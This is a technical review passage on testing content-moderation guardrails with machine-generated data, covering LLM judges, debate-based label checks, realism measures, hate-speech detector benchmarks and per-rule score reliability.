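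| Respect for vegan diets | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Cultural norms | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Medical advice | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The comparison favours the judges, which seem to match or beat people on three of the four rules. The first column compares one person with the average of the other two, while the second compares the average of three judges with the average of three people. Averaging reduces the effect of individual errors, so the second column would tend to be higher even if each judge were only as reliable as a person. The tie on medical advice therefore probably means that a single judge was less reliable than a single person.

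Human labelers disagreed a lot about content for under-13s, much as they did about BingoGuard's severity levels. A judge can't do much about this because there is no clear right answer to match, so the tester needs to make the rule more precise.

The cultural result is more worrying. People agreed with each other fairly well, so the rule had a reasonably stable meaning, but the judges didn't apply it in the same way. Command-R's agreement with people was only 0.05. Qwen2.5 reached 0.48 alone, so averaging it with the other two made the labels worse. On medical advice, Gemma alone (0.72) also did better than the average. Averaging helps when judges make different random mistakes, but not when one judge misunderstands the rule. The judges seem to have made different random mistakes on the under-13 and vegan rules, where the average beat every single judge.

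Fatehkia and colleagues' filter, which was trained on the judges' scores, shows the same pattern. It differed from the human average by more than two points on 10.3% of the cultural examples but 0.8% of the vegan ones. Judges that agree with people on one rule may not agree with them on another, so a tester should compare each judge with people on several kinds of rule before averaging the judges' scores.

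### Debate between models

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, April 2026) presents a more elaborate check. Its method produces training data for guardrails that enforce an operator's own rules. A generator receives an intended label and writes a text close to the boundary, along with its reasons for the label. A second model, the advocate, always defends that label. Two judges assess the text and the advocate's arguments for up to two rounds. If both judges agree with the label, the text goes into the dataset. Otherwise the generator revises the text in response to their objections, and after too many failures the method discards it.

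To test the effect of the debate, Mazza and Levi trained guardrails on data made with it, data made without it, and data from a single model that criticised and revised its own output. The table gives each guardrail's accuracy.

| Check on the training data | Human-labelled test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One model revises its own work | 0.53 | 0.65 |

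Without a check on the labels, the guardrail did little better than guessing on the human-labelled test, which suggests that many of the generated labels were wrong. Because the generator was asked for borderline cases, its labels were probably less accurate than if it had been asked for plain violations. The debate improves texts as well as rejecting them, so some of the gain may come from better writing.

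In one published debate, the judges appear to count the advocate's agreement as an independent opinion. The advocate defends the intended label in every debate, so its agreement is no evidence that the label is right. The judges have to decide whether a text about how an ingredient in flu vaccines works contains health advice. The first judge initially says yes, then changes its answer, noting that both other models disagree. The second judge mentions that the advocate supports its view. Their final answer, no health advice, seems correct, but in other debates the judges might accept a wrong label because the advocate agrees with it. A tester could reduce this risk by telling the judges that the advocate must defend the intended label, or by recording their answers before the advocate argues.

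Discarding texts that judges can't agree on also weakens a test. Some of these texts are mislabeled, but others are the subtle violations that a guardrail is most likely to miss, so it is better to have people review them than to delete them.

### Realistic text can still have the wrong label

Fence's discriminator judges only whether a text seems real. Another model uses its explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, and the cycle repeats until the changes bring little improvement. Nothing in this process checks whether a query breaks the rule.

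Lakara and colleagues compared data from this full process with data from a single pass through the generator. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, on each dataset and tested both versions on real queries that people had labelled. They scored each version by macro F1, the average of the F1 for safe queries and the F1 for unsafe ones.

| Guardrail's task | One pass | Full process |
|---|---|---|
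| Detect off-topic queries | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Detect attempts to manipulate the chatbot | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The off-topic test had 154 safe queries and 46 unsafe ones. A guardrail that passes everything would get a macro F1 of about 0.44 on it, so the model learned almost nothing useful from the one-pass data. That guardrail would also get 77% accuracy, slightly more than the 76% from the full process. This is the reverse of the flag-everything problem, and it shows why a test needs enough safe and unsafe text.

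The results suggest that making the text more realistic helps, at least in training. They don't show how many labels were right in either version, so a test builder who uses this method still needs to check the labels separately.

### When the writer, judge and guardrail are related

A judge is most useful as a check when its mistakes differ from those of the generator and the guardrail. Models from the same family often share training data and methods, so they may misclassify the same texts. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 real violations, and a judge and guardrail from the same family both misclassify the same 100 veiled ones as harmless. The judge removes these 100, and the guardrail catches the remaining 900. The guardrail's measured recall is then 100%, although it detects only 90% of the original violations.

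This overlap is common. In PAM, a Gemma model wrote some of the questions and answers, a larger Gemma was one of the judges, and the filter was a small Gemma. Fatehkia and colleagues got similar results when they built the filter on other models, so the shared family doesn't seem to have helped the Gemma filter much. More importantly, the final comparison used human ratings, which none of these models had influenced.

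BARRED used GPT-5-mini as the generator and both judges. Mazza and Levi also tested it as a guardrail. On the health advice task, it scored 94% on the synthetic test and 73% on the human-labelled one, a gap of 21 points. For the six other models they hadn't trained themselves, the gap was between 6 and 18 points. This could mean that texts from its own model family were easier for GPT-5-mini to classify. But the evidence is weak, because on a task about repeated messages it did slightly worse on the synthetic test than on the human-labelled one.

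A person checked every label in the synthetic tests, so label errors are unlikely to explain the gap on health advice. Even with correct labels, a test can favour a guardrail from the same model family as its generator if the generator doesn't produce the kinds of text that models in that family classify poorly.

Using a judge from a different family is sensible but may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues found that guardrails worked better when they started from a model without safety training. They suspect that safety training teaches a model a broad standard of harm, such as that every discussion of explosives is dangerous, which conflicts with narrower rules. Judges from several families could have learned the same broad standard and so assign the same wrong label.

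### How many texts people need to read

People can estimate the dataset's error rate by reading a random sample. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 400 texts will typically give an estimate within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate. At 30 seconds per text, three readers who each read the full sample would need ten hours in total. They should see the rule with its exceptions, but not the intended label, which might influence them.

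The tester can then correct the measured recall. In the earlier example, 10% of the "unsafe" texts were compliant, and the guardrail flagged 5% of those:

(0.815 − 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.90

The correction must use the flag rate for mislabelled texts rather than for permitted texts in general. Mislabelled texts often come close to violating the policy, so a guardrail may flag them much more often than ordinary posts. A sample of 400 would contain only about 40 mislabelled texts, so the corrected figure is still uncertain.

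A random sample can also miss a rule for which every label is wrong, for example because the extraction dropped an exception. To catch this, someone should read at least one forbidden and one permitted text for each rule. For the 3,061 rules in Kang and colleagues' dataset, this would take one person about 51 hours.

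## Comparing generated violations with what people write

A generated text can break the rule and carry the right label but still be unlike anything a person would post. A guardrail that catches 90% of such texts may not catch 90% of real violations. To measure how much generated violations differ from real ones, a tester first has to decide which real texts the generated ones should resemble.

### What the examples should resemble

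Most of the posts a platform's moderation model checks are written by people, but some are written by machines. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a language model trained on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for racism. Bots using this model wrote 15,000 posts in one day, around 10% of the day's total.

Forum posts are a poor reference for the requests that a chatbot guardrail checks, because people write different things to a chatbot than to each other. A man who wants a woman's home address asks her or her friends for it on the gardening forum, but asks a chatbot how to find it.

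If the guardrail checks a chatbot's replies, the real texts are machine-written, so test examples can sound like a chatbot. But their style should match that of the chatbot being checked, and an old uncensored model may write quite differently from a current chatbot that a user has tricked into answering.

### Ways to measure the difference

The simplest measure is vocabulary, the number of different words (or insults) in a set of texts. Larger sets contain more different words, so the sets should be the same size. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared people's answers to general questions with language models' answers. As they added more text, the human vocabulary grew much faster than any model's.

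The ratio of different words to total words can be a misleading measure of variety when the amounts of text differ. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o write abusive comments on real Reddit threads, with and without invented user profiles. The comments with profiles contained 2,152 different words and those without contained only 152, yet the ratio was 0.056 with profiles and 0.367 without. GPT-4o often refused when it had no profile, which left less text, and words repeat less in a small amount of text.

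Self-BLEU measures repeated phrasing by checking how many of each text's short word sequences also occur in the other texts and averaging the results. If a hundred generated posts all contain "what's your home address", self-BLEU will be high even if every post mentions a different plant. Schaffelder and Gatt reversed the scale so that 100 means no overlap. On that scale, human texts scored 89.15 and model texts 79.60.

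Embedding distance measures how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and the tester calculates the distance between the lists. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the human answers were only slightly more varied in meaning than the models' answers (0.971 versus 0.951), although the models' wording was more uniform.

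Two sets of texts may score the same on these measures of variety yet have nothing in common, so a tester should also measure how similar the generated texts are to real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The average similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts but 0.055 between those prompts and the real queries.

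AdvBench is an early example of a test written by an uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, which wrote all 520 of its prompts according to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026). When researchers combined AdvBench with HarmBench and a third set, then removed near-duplicates and a handful of prohibited items, only 360 AdvBench prompts remained, compared with all 200 from HarmBench. So AdvBench has less variety than its size suggests. Its distance from real queries is harder to interpret because most real queries are harmless and so concern different subjects. The benchmarks could still be close to real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

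A tester can also train a classifier to tell generated texts from real ones, much like the discriminator in Fence. If it gets only half of a balanced set of new texts right, it can't tell them apart. High accuracy is a warning that the two sets differ, but the classifier may be relying on something trivial, such as punctuation, that doesn't affect the guardrail. The tester can check for this by looking at which features the classifier uses.

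Finally, people can judge the texts. For *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three people each read 400 samples from a collection of generated hate speech and other statements about identity groups, and classified 59% of them as human-written. This figure means little without knowing how often the same readers recognise real posts as human. The naturalness ratings are easier to interpret because real posts were rated too. Generated samples averaged 4.06 out of 5, and real posts averaged 4.47. But readers who judge texts one at a time may not notice that hundreds of them share the same phrasing, so human judgement can't replace measures such as self-BLEU.

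### Fewer refusals didn't bring human variety

Detoxification models rewrite toxic text politely without changing its meaning, and they learn to do this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested whether language models could write the toxic half of these pairs. They used five models whose refusals they had disabled, which might be expected to make the models write more like real rule-breakers.

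The models rewrote negative reviews from one dataset and neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences paired with neutral versions. The same small model was then trained separately on each of the ten generated datasets and on the human one, and every version was tested on human-written toxic sentences from ParaDetox. The score combines how polite, fluent and faithful to the original the rewritten sentences are.

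| Writer of the toxic sentences | Distinct insults (neutral sentences) | Score | Distinct insults (negative reviews) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | 0.481 | – | – |
| Llama 3, small | 342 | 0.434 | 353 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3, large | 293 | 0.451 | 326 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.428 | 363 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.455 | 386 | 0.338 |
| Cogito v1 8B | 310 | 0.459 | 371 | 0.334 |

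All ten generated datasets had fewer distinct insults than the human one and gave worse results. Every generator used more distinct insults with the reviews than with the neutral sentences but scored much lower on the reviews, so the table is weak support for Pletenev and colleagues' conclusion that a lack of variety caused the lower scores. The reviews seem to have scored low mainly because adding insults to an already negative review often changed its meaning.

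The team also found that the models overused certain words. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, more than its next four most common toxic terms combined. The most common term in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The instructions asked for profanity where possible, which probably encouraged the repetition. But the small Llama 3 used its top five terms about as evenly as people did, and still scored lower than Qwen3 32B.

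The human data had another advantage, because the test sentences came from the same dataset. In a side-by-side comparison, the version trained on human data won 51% to 62% of the decisions that weren't ties, and the low end of that range is close to an even split. The judge was GPT-4.1, although the paper calls this a human evaluation.

The experiment shows that removing refusals was not enough to match the variety of human insults. It is weaker evidence about test sets, because the generated text was used only for training. Repetition in training data teaches a model a narrow skill, and in a test set it can also make the score misleading. A guardrail that detects the generator's most common swear word would score well on thousands of similar texts and might still miss rarer insults.

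*The Parrot Dilemma* (Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers for ten tasks, such as detecting condescension. Adding human-labelled examples generally worked as well as or better than adding examples from GPT-4 or Llama 2. The exceptions were tasks with many categories, some of them rare, where the generated text helped by adding examples of the rare categories. Testers looking for rare violations face a similar shortage of examples.

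### How detectors handle generated and human hate speech

HateBench tests detectors directly. Shen and colleagues collected 11,016 outputs from six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two researchers labelled each output by hand, and a third settled disagreements. After removing 3,178 refusals, the team had 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 others.

They ran eight hate speech detectors on these texts and on the Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Becker and colleagues repeated both tests in 2026 with a newer version of OpenAI's moderation tool. The table shows the F1 scores.

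| Detector | Generated texts, 2025 | Human posts, 2025 | Generated texts, 2026 | Human posts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.632 | 0.838 | 0.520 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.660 | 0.818 | 0.549 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.679 | 0.819 | 0.484 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.548 | 0.793 | 0.578 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.581 |
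| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.558 | 0.722 | 0.472 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.543 | 0.811 | 0.593 |

In both studies, every detector did worse on human posts than on generated ones, so a test made only of these generated texts would have overstated how well the detectors work. Labels may explain part of the gap. MHS rates hatefulness on a continuous scale, so researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn the ratings into yes/no labels, and posts near the cut-off are hard for any detector to get right.

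Shen and colleagues warn that detectors are less effective on text from newer models. Google's Perspective had an F1 of 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts but 0.621 on GPT-4's, while TweetHate's F1 barely changed, from 0.840 to 0.824. False alarms seem to explain much of Perspective's drop. Its accuracy on non-hateful texts fell from 0.815 to 0.463, and 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. The jailbreak prompts probably caused much of this profanity.

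GPT-4's texts, which were the hardest generated texts for most of the detectors, were also the furthest from human posts when the team plotted embeddings of samples from each source.

Becker and colleagues found a similar drop for GPT-4 when they reran the detectors on the original texts, with Perspective scoring 0.933 on GPT-3.5 and 0.613 on GPT-4. They say the problem extends to GPT-5, but their data can't show this because GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful texts to test the detectors on. On their newly generated texts, OpenAI's moderation tool had the highest F1, 0.891. They suspect it benefited because another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, labeled the texts.

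Generated texts can also mislead developers about a model's weaknesses. On human posts, Perspective did better on texts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people (F1 of 0.804 to 0.847) than on texts about straight people (0.757). On generated texts, it did worse on the first three groups (0.667 to 0.751) than on straight people (0.834). A developer who used the generated texts to decide which group needed more training data could easily choose the wrong one.

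### A harder test isn't always more realistic

Guardrails missed queries generated by NodeSyn, a method from Google, more often than they missed human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues first divide a policy into three levels of topics, using a model trained on expert examples to write the most specific topics. Another model searches for publications on each topic and notes which groups of people they concern. The generator then writes queries from the viewpoint of those groups.

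The team compared NodeSyn's self-harm queries with human-written texts and with queries from a model given only a short policy definition. The table shows the share of each set that three guardrails passed as safe.

| Guardrail | Human-written | Simple generation | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |

Rashid and colleagues see this as a serious weakness in the guardrails, which they think recognise explicit content but miss nuanced queries. They argue that NodeSyn's queries reflect documented harms and cover subjects that a small group of writers might not think of. Each query is labelled with its topic and user group, so testers can trace failures. The method may also spare people from imagining traumatic situations all day.

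They also sent the queries to four chatbots and had a model rate the replies. On average, 16.5% of the replies to NodeSyn's self-harm queries were unsafe, compared with 7.9% for the human-written texts. This is the best evidence that the queries are useful, because a query that draws a harmful reply from a chatbot is worth testing even if few people would send it.

But a guardrail may have been right to pass many of these queries. Human reviewers checked that the queries were relevant to self-harm, not that they broke the policy. Some were written for researchers or healthcare professionals, including every query about previous self-harm episodes. For example, a nurse who asks how to talk to a patient about past injuries isn't breaking any rule. The ratings of the chatbots' replies have a similar problem, since a reply could be rated risky for leaving out sources of help, which a researcher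 may not need.

The human-written texts are also a questionable reference, because they are social media forum posts from a dataset for detecting suicidal thoughts, while the generated texts are chatbot queries. Differences between the two sets could come from the type of text as well as from whether a person or a model wrote it.

A tester can always make a test harder by making the violations vaguer, but eventually the texts no longer break the rule, and a guardrail is right to allow them. A high miss rate can therefore mean either that the guardrail misses real violations or that the texts aren't violations. Only people who check the texts against the rule can tell which explanation is right.

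Lee and colleagues' generated comments raise the same question. In their main experiment, the comments imitated trolling, and four detectors caught an average of 13.5% of them, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% for two older, human-written sets. The team suggests that the older sets have become predictable. In this case people did check a sample of 100 comments, half of them meant to be harmful, and a majority vote matched the intended label 96% of the time. The comments therefore seem harmful, but it is less clear whether they break the rules that the detectors enforce. One published example is sarcasm about celebrities' usernames, which few policies forbid.

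### Whether both kinds of test rank guardrails alike

A test with unrealistic texts could still be useful for choosing a guardrail if it ranked the candidates correctly. The evidence on whether such tests do this is mixed.

In the original HateBench study, the ranking of detectors on generated texts was close to their ranking on human posts, with a rank correlation of 0.83. TweetHate came first and Detoxify (Unbiased) last on both. In the 2026 repeat, the correlation was only 0.29, although the generated texts were the same.

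The thresholds probably explain much of the change. Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximize F1, apparently on generated text, and such a threshold may not suit human posts. The new thresholds could cause problems even on generated text. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, an error that didn't appear in the original results.

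NodeSyn shows a clearer difference between generated and human-written queries. Guardrail C let through the fewest self-harm queries from both generated sets but the most from the human-written set. A tester who relied on either generated set would have chosen the guardrail that did worst on the human-written queries.

Lee and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They generated comments in the four categories of a human-written dataset called CADD. The four detectors' average accuracy fell from 63% on the human texts to 31% on the generated ones, but they ranked in the same order on both. On the trolling comments, only the two weakest detectors swapped places.

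Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that human datasets are often inconsistent with each other, which makes these differences matter more. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for four detectors on HateBench's generated texts and three sets of human posts.

| Detector | HateBench (generated) | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.3 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 55.5 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 |
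| LFTW | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 |
| Detoxify | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

Llama Guard 3 ranks first on the generated texts and on HateXplain, but last on MHS. The ranking on the generated texts is closer to the HateXplain ranking than the MHS ranking is. So a change in ranking doesn't prove that generated text is unrealistic, because two collections of real posts can differ just as much. The best reference is text from the setting where the guardrail will be used.

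All of these comparisons except NodeSyn's concern hate speech or abusive posts. Generated chatbot requests could be compared with ToxicChat, which *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as around 10,166 prompts from real users, or with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. No study seems to have ranked the same guardrails both on one of these datasets and on examples generated from written rules. Such a study would be fairly easy to run, since the guardrails and both kinds of data are already available.

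### Making generated text more like people's

Giving the generator real examples is the remedy with the most direct evidence. *SLURG* (2025) had a model write comments containing faulty arguments and measured the share of words in each sentence that occurred only once. The average was 0.762 without examples and 0.852 when the model saw more real, labelled ones. Real comments scored 0.887 on Reddit and 0.872 on 4chan, so the examples closed most of the gap on this measure.

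Rewriting real violations keeps even closer to the source. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used uncensored models to rewrite 200 harmful 4chan posts, and OpenAI's moderation tool still classified 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The paper's tests found no significant difference between these 184 rewrites and their originals. This is the best evidence that uncensored models can produce usable stand-ins for real posts. But a test on 184 pairs could easily miss a small difference, and the tests excluded the rewrites that the moderation tool no longer classified as harmful.

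If a new rule has no known violations to copy, the tester can still give the generator permitted posts from the same platform, so that its examples match the usual length, slang and subjects. Lee and colleagues did something similar by placing each comment in a real Reddit thread. The thread alone wasn't enough, because GPT-4o's comments on the same thread were all much alike.

Adding user profiles made the generated texts more varied. Each profile described an invented person's background, interests and way of provoking others. With profiles, the vocabulary of the Llama 3.1 comments grew from 4,044 to 6,776 words, and self-BLEU fell from 3.9 to 1.7. Zhang and colleagues found that profiles also raised the average embedding distance between GPT-4o-mini's texts from 0.42 to 0.58.

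*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), however, tested profiles on shopping queries and found that describing the shopper made almost no difference to the variety of two-word sequences. Instructions about sentence form made a large difference. Profiles for a moderation test should therefore probably describe how a person writes as well as who they are.

Using several generators also adds variety. Zhang and colleagues used eight and assigned each part of the range of meanings in the combined texts to the model whose texts were closest. Claude 3 Haiku refused so often that it wrote only 2.4% of the texts, but its texts were closest for 5.8% of the range. Schaffelder and Gatt found that models fine-tuned on text from several generators predicted human writing better than models fine-tuned on text from one. This suggests that text from several generators is closer to human text,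 at least for general questions and answers.

There is less evidence that human review improves realism, and much depends on what the reviewers are asked. NodeSyn's reviewers judged only 2% of the self-harm queries irrelevant, but that check doesn't show whether anyone would write the rest. A better approach is to mix generated texts with real ones, ask people who know the platform which are fake and why, and then correct the generator's instructions. Moderators would be good reviewers because they have seen how people break the rules.

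Even with these remedies, the tester should keep a small set of real violations that the generator never sees. With 300 of them, a measured recall of 80% will typically be off by about two percentage points. If the guardrails rank differently on the real and generated sets, by more than chance would explain, the tester should trust the real set and check which generated texts caused the difference.

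## Reading the guardrail scores

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on the examples they had generated in eight domains. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for six of the guardrails. Where a domain has several parts, the score is the average across them. About half the texts in each domain are permitted, so a guardrail that flagged every text would score about 67 in every column.

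| Guardrail | Social media | Regulation | HR | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71 | 73 | 79 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 85 |
| MDJudge 2 | 75 | 73 | 78 | 77 | 66 | 78 | 57 | 89 |
| WildGuard | 75 | 62 | 74 | 87 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 80 |
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | 77 | 63 | 70 | 86 | 71 | 63 | 49 | 84 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64 | 6 | 38 | 59 | 57 | 34 | 39 | 84 |
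| MDJudge 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

LLM Guard scores best on social media but worse than Granite Guardian, MDJudge 2 and WildGuard on education and code. A company choosing a guardrail for a tutoring app could pick the wrong one if it relied on the social media scores.

None of the 19 guardrails reached an F1 of 67 on code, the score from flagging everything. A lower score doesn't make a guardrail useless, though. The larger Granite Guardian (5B) scored highest, with an F1 of 64, and caught 51% of the violations. These figures imply a precision of about 86%, far better than the 50% from flagging everything.

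High recall can be just as misleading. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the forbidden law requests, more than any other guardrail, but its F1 of 62 implies a precision of about 49%, meaning that about half of the requests it flagged were permitted.

### Inside one platform

Scores differ even more between the categories of a single policy. For Instagram, Kang and colleagues sorted 137 rules into 23 categories. They report an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. In their detailed results, the 19 guardrail scores for each category average 0.64 and 0.24, which is still a large gap. The team may have left out the two weakest guardrails, since doing so brings the averages close to the reported ones.

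ShieldGemma (9B) is the extreme case, scoring 0.859 on hate speech and zero on identity misrepresentation. Readers can't infer either score from its Instagram average of 0.377. No guardrail scored above 0.6 on identity misrepresentation. Some of these violations may be impossible to recognise from the text, since a post under a false name can look exactly like a post under a real one.

Category scores also show what changes between versions of a guardrail. These are the Instagram results for four versions of Llama Guard:

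| Version | Average F1 | Forbidden texts flagged | Permitted texts flagged | F1 on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.294 | 20.0% | 1.5% | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 35.3% | 3.4% | 0.620 |
| 3 (8B) | 0.575 | 45.3% | 6.6% | 0.777 |
| 4 | 0.605 | 51.0% | 15.7% | 0.734 |

The average F1 doubled, mostly because later versions cover subjects that the first one barely recognised. On misinformation, for example, F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the hate speech score fell between the last two versions. Kang and colleagues treat this as if the newer model had lost some of its ability to spot hate speech, and they warn developers about "risk forgetting".

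Version 4 had a lower F1 on hate speech than version 3 because it flagged more of the permitted texts in that category, 15.9% compared with 5.0%. It caught about as much of the hate speech, 67.2% compared with 66.8%. A developer who read only the F1 might add more hate speech to the training data, even though the model needs more permitted texts about the same groups.

### How much one rule's score can tell

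Kang and colleagues publish scores by category rather than by rule. A guardrail can therefore score well on a category of ten rules even if it never enforces one of them. Scoring each rule separately would reveal this, but there would soon be too few examples per rule for a reliable score.

Suppose a guardrail catches seven of ten violations of the gardening forum's rule about home addresses. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recall rates that fit this result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, puts the centre and half-width of the interval at:

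- Centre: (0.7 + 3.84/20) / (1 + 3.84/10) ≈ 0.644
- Half-width: 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 3.84/400) / (1 + 3.84/10) ≈ 0.248

If a guardrail catches 7 of 10 test posts that violate a policy, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so it may miss more than half of such posts or only one in nine. If it catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%.

The law domain has 2,000 requests for 200 rules. Half of the requests are permitted, which leaves five violations per rule. If a guardrail catches four of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on that rule runs from 38% to 96%. The Instagram domain has about 62 forbidden texts per rule, but some of them repeat another post and add a request to a chatbot. A guardrail that misses the original post will often miss the repeat too, so these 62 texts carry less information than 62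 separate ones.

Small samples also mislead a tester looking for the rules a guardrail enforces worst. If a guardrail catches exactly 80% of violations of every one of 1,000 rules and is tested on ten violations of each, it will catch five or fewer for about 33 rules by chance alone. Those rules would look weakest even though the guardrail enforces all 1,000 equally well. The tester should generate new examples for the lowest-scoring rules and run the guardrail again before anyone tries to fix it.

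### Are the guardrails too cautious about flagging?

Across the social media rules, the guardrails had an average precision of 0.701 and an average recall of 0.479. Kang and colleagues see this as a conservative bias, meaning that guardrails tend to miss violations rather than raise false alarms.

The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look. Dividing precision by recall cancels out the true positives:

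precision / recall = violations / flagged texts

Precision is higher than recall whenever a guardrail flags fewer texts than there are violations in the test. Half the texts in this test were violations, so precision of 0.701 and recall of 0.479 imply that the guardrails flagged about 20% of the permitted texts. If only 1% of texts broke a rule, recall would stay at 0.479 but precision would drop to about 0.02, meaning that about 98% of the flagged texts would be permitted.

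The average also combines guardrails that flag texts at very different rates. WildGuard, LLM Guard and the small Granite Guardian flagged more social media texts than there were violations, while MDJudge 1 flagged almost nothing.

Much of the low recall probably comes from rules that the guardrails were never built to enforce. The team kept each guardrail's default configuration, following its tutorial or instructions, which implies that the guardrails applied their developers' own categories and didn't see the rule behind each text. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety fits this explanation well. On Instagram it scored 0.438 on suicide and self-injury and 0.418 on graphic violence, but 0.012 on fraud and zero on intellectual property. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the cybersecurity violations and 4% of those under the EU AI Act. These differences between categories don't look like the result of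 a general reluctance to flag text.

These are still the right scores for an operator who plans to use a guardrail without modification, because they measure how closely its built-in policy matches the operator's own. They are weak evidence of how well the guardrail could apply a rule that someone gave it.

Wrong labels would also lower recall, as the earlier calculation showed, but they can't explain why WildGuard caught 86% of the forbidden Instagram texts and Azure caught 12% of the same texts. They could matter more in categories where every guardrail did badly.

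The format of the text is another possible cause. MDJudge's developers introduced it to judge questions together with their answers, so a post or request on its own may be the wrong input for the first version. That version flagged 0.7% of the forbidden Instagram texts and almost none of the permitted ones, which looks more like the result of a format mismatch than an assessment of the content. Input format gets more attention in newer comparisons. *UniGuard* (2026) groups the guardrails it tests by what they were designed to check, such as chat messages, an AI agent's sequence of actions, or compliance with a policy.

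Kang and colleagues compared guardrails' scores on conversations and single texts for code and cybersecurity. They left out five guardrails with an F1 below 0.1. Of the other 14, 12 did better on conversations in the code domain and 13 did in cybersecurity, with F1 improving by over 5% on average. The team attributes this to the extra context in a conversation, which is plausible. But a longer text also offers more chances to find something suspicious, and on a balanced test a guardrail can raise its F1 by flagging more of everything. Separate false positive rates for conversations and single texts would show which explanation is right. The exclusions probably also removed MDJudge 1 from the code comparison, where its result would have been especially informative.

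### Guardrails that read the rule

Guardrails such as gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard receive the policy together with the text, so a missing category can't explain their low scores. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested several models this way on two datasets. The first, GuardSet-X, appears to be Kang and colleagues' dataset under an earlier name, although the citation points to a different paper. The second is a modified version of DynaBench, in which each text comes with about 14 rules on average.

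| Model | F1 on GuardSet-X | F1 on modified DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, an ordinary chat model | 71.9 | 26.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 79.3 | 53.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 79.7 | 56.6 |
| LPG-4B, the team's own guardrail | 96.9 | 58.8 |

DynaGuard's scores on GuardSet-X are respectable but no better than the small Granite Guardian's in several of Kang and colleagues' domains. The two studies may have used different selections of texts, so their scores can't be compared closely.

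The more useful experiments changed the policy and kept the text the same. When Li and colleagues removed all the rules, F1 fell below 6 for all three models they tested, including DynaGuard-8B, because the models mostly answered "safe". So these models depend on having a policy, and a test that omitted it would badly underrate them.

The team then removed only the rules that each forbidden text broke, so the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. It seems to have reacted more to the text's general harmfulness than to the rule. Reordering the rules, which didn't change the policy's meaning, also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on GuardSet-X from 81.7% to 74.2%.

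A tester could run the guardrail on each text twice, once with the rule the text is supposed to break and once without it. Rule-conditioned examples suit this check because the tester already knows which rule that is. Someone has to check that the text doesn't also break another rule on the list, as threats and harassment often do.

Longer policies remain difficult. *SafePyramid* tested ten leading general-purpose models and five guardrails that accept a policy, and found all of them far from reliable, especially when rules depended on each other or used newly defined concepts. Checking one rule at a time improved the results. An operator could do the same, but would have to run the guardrail once per rule.

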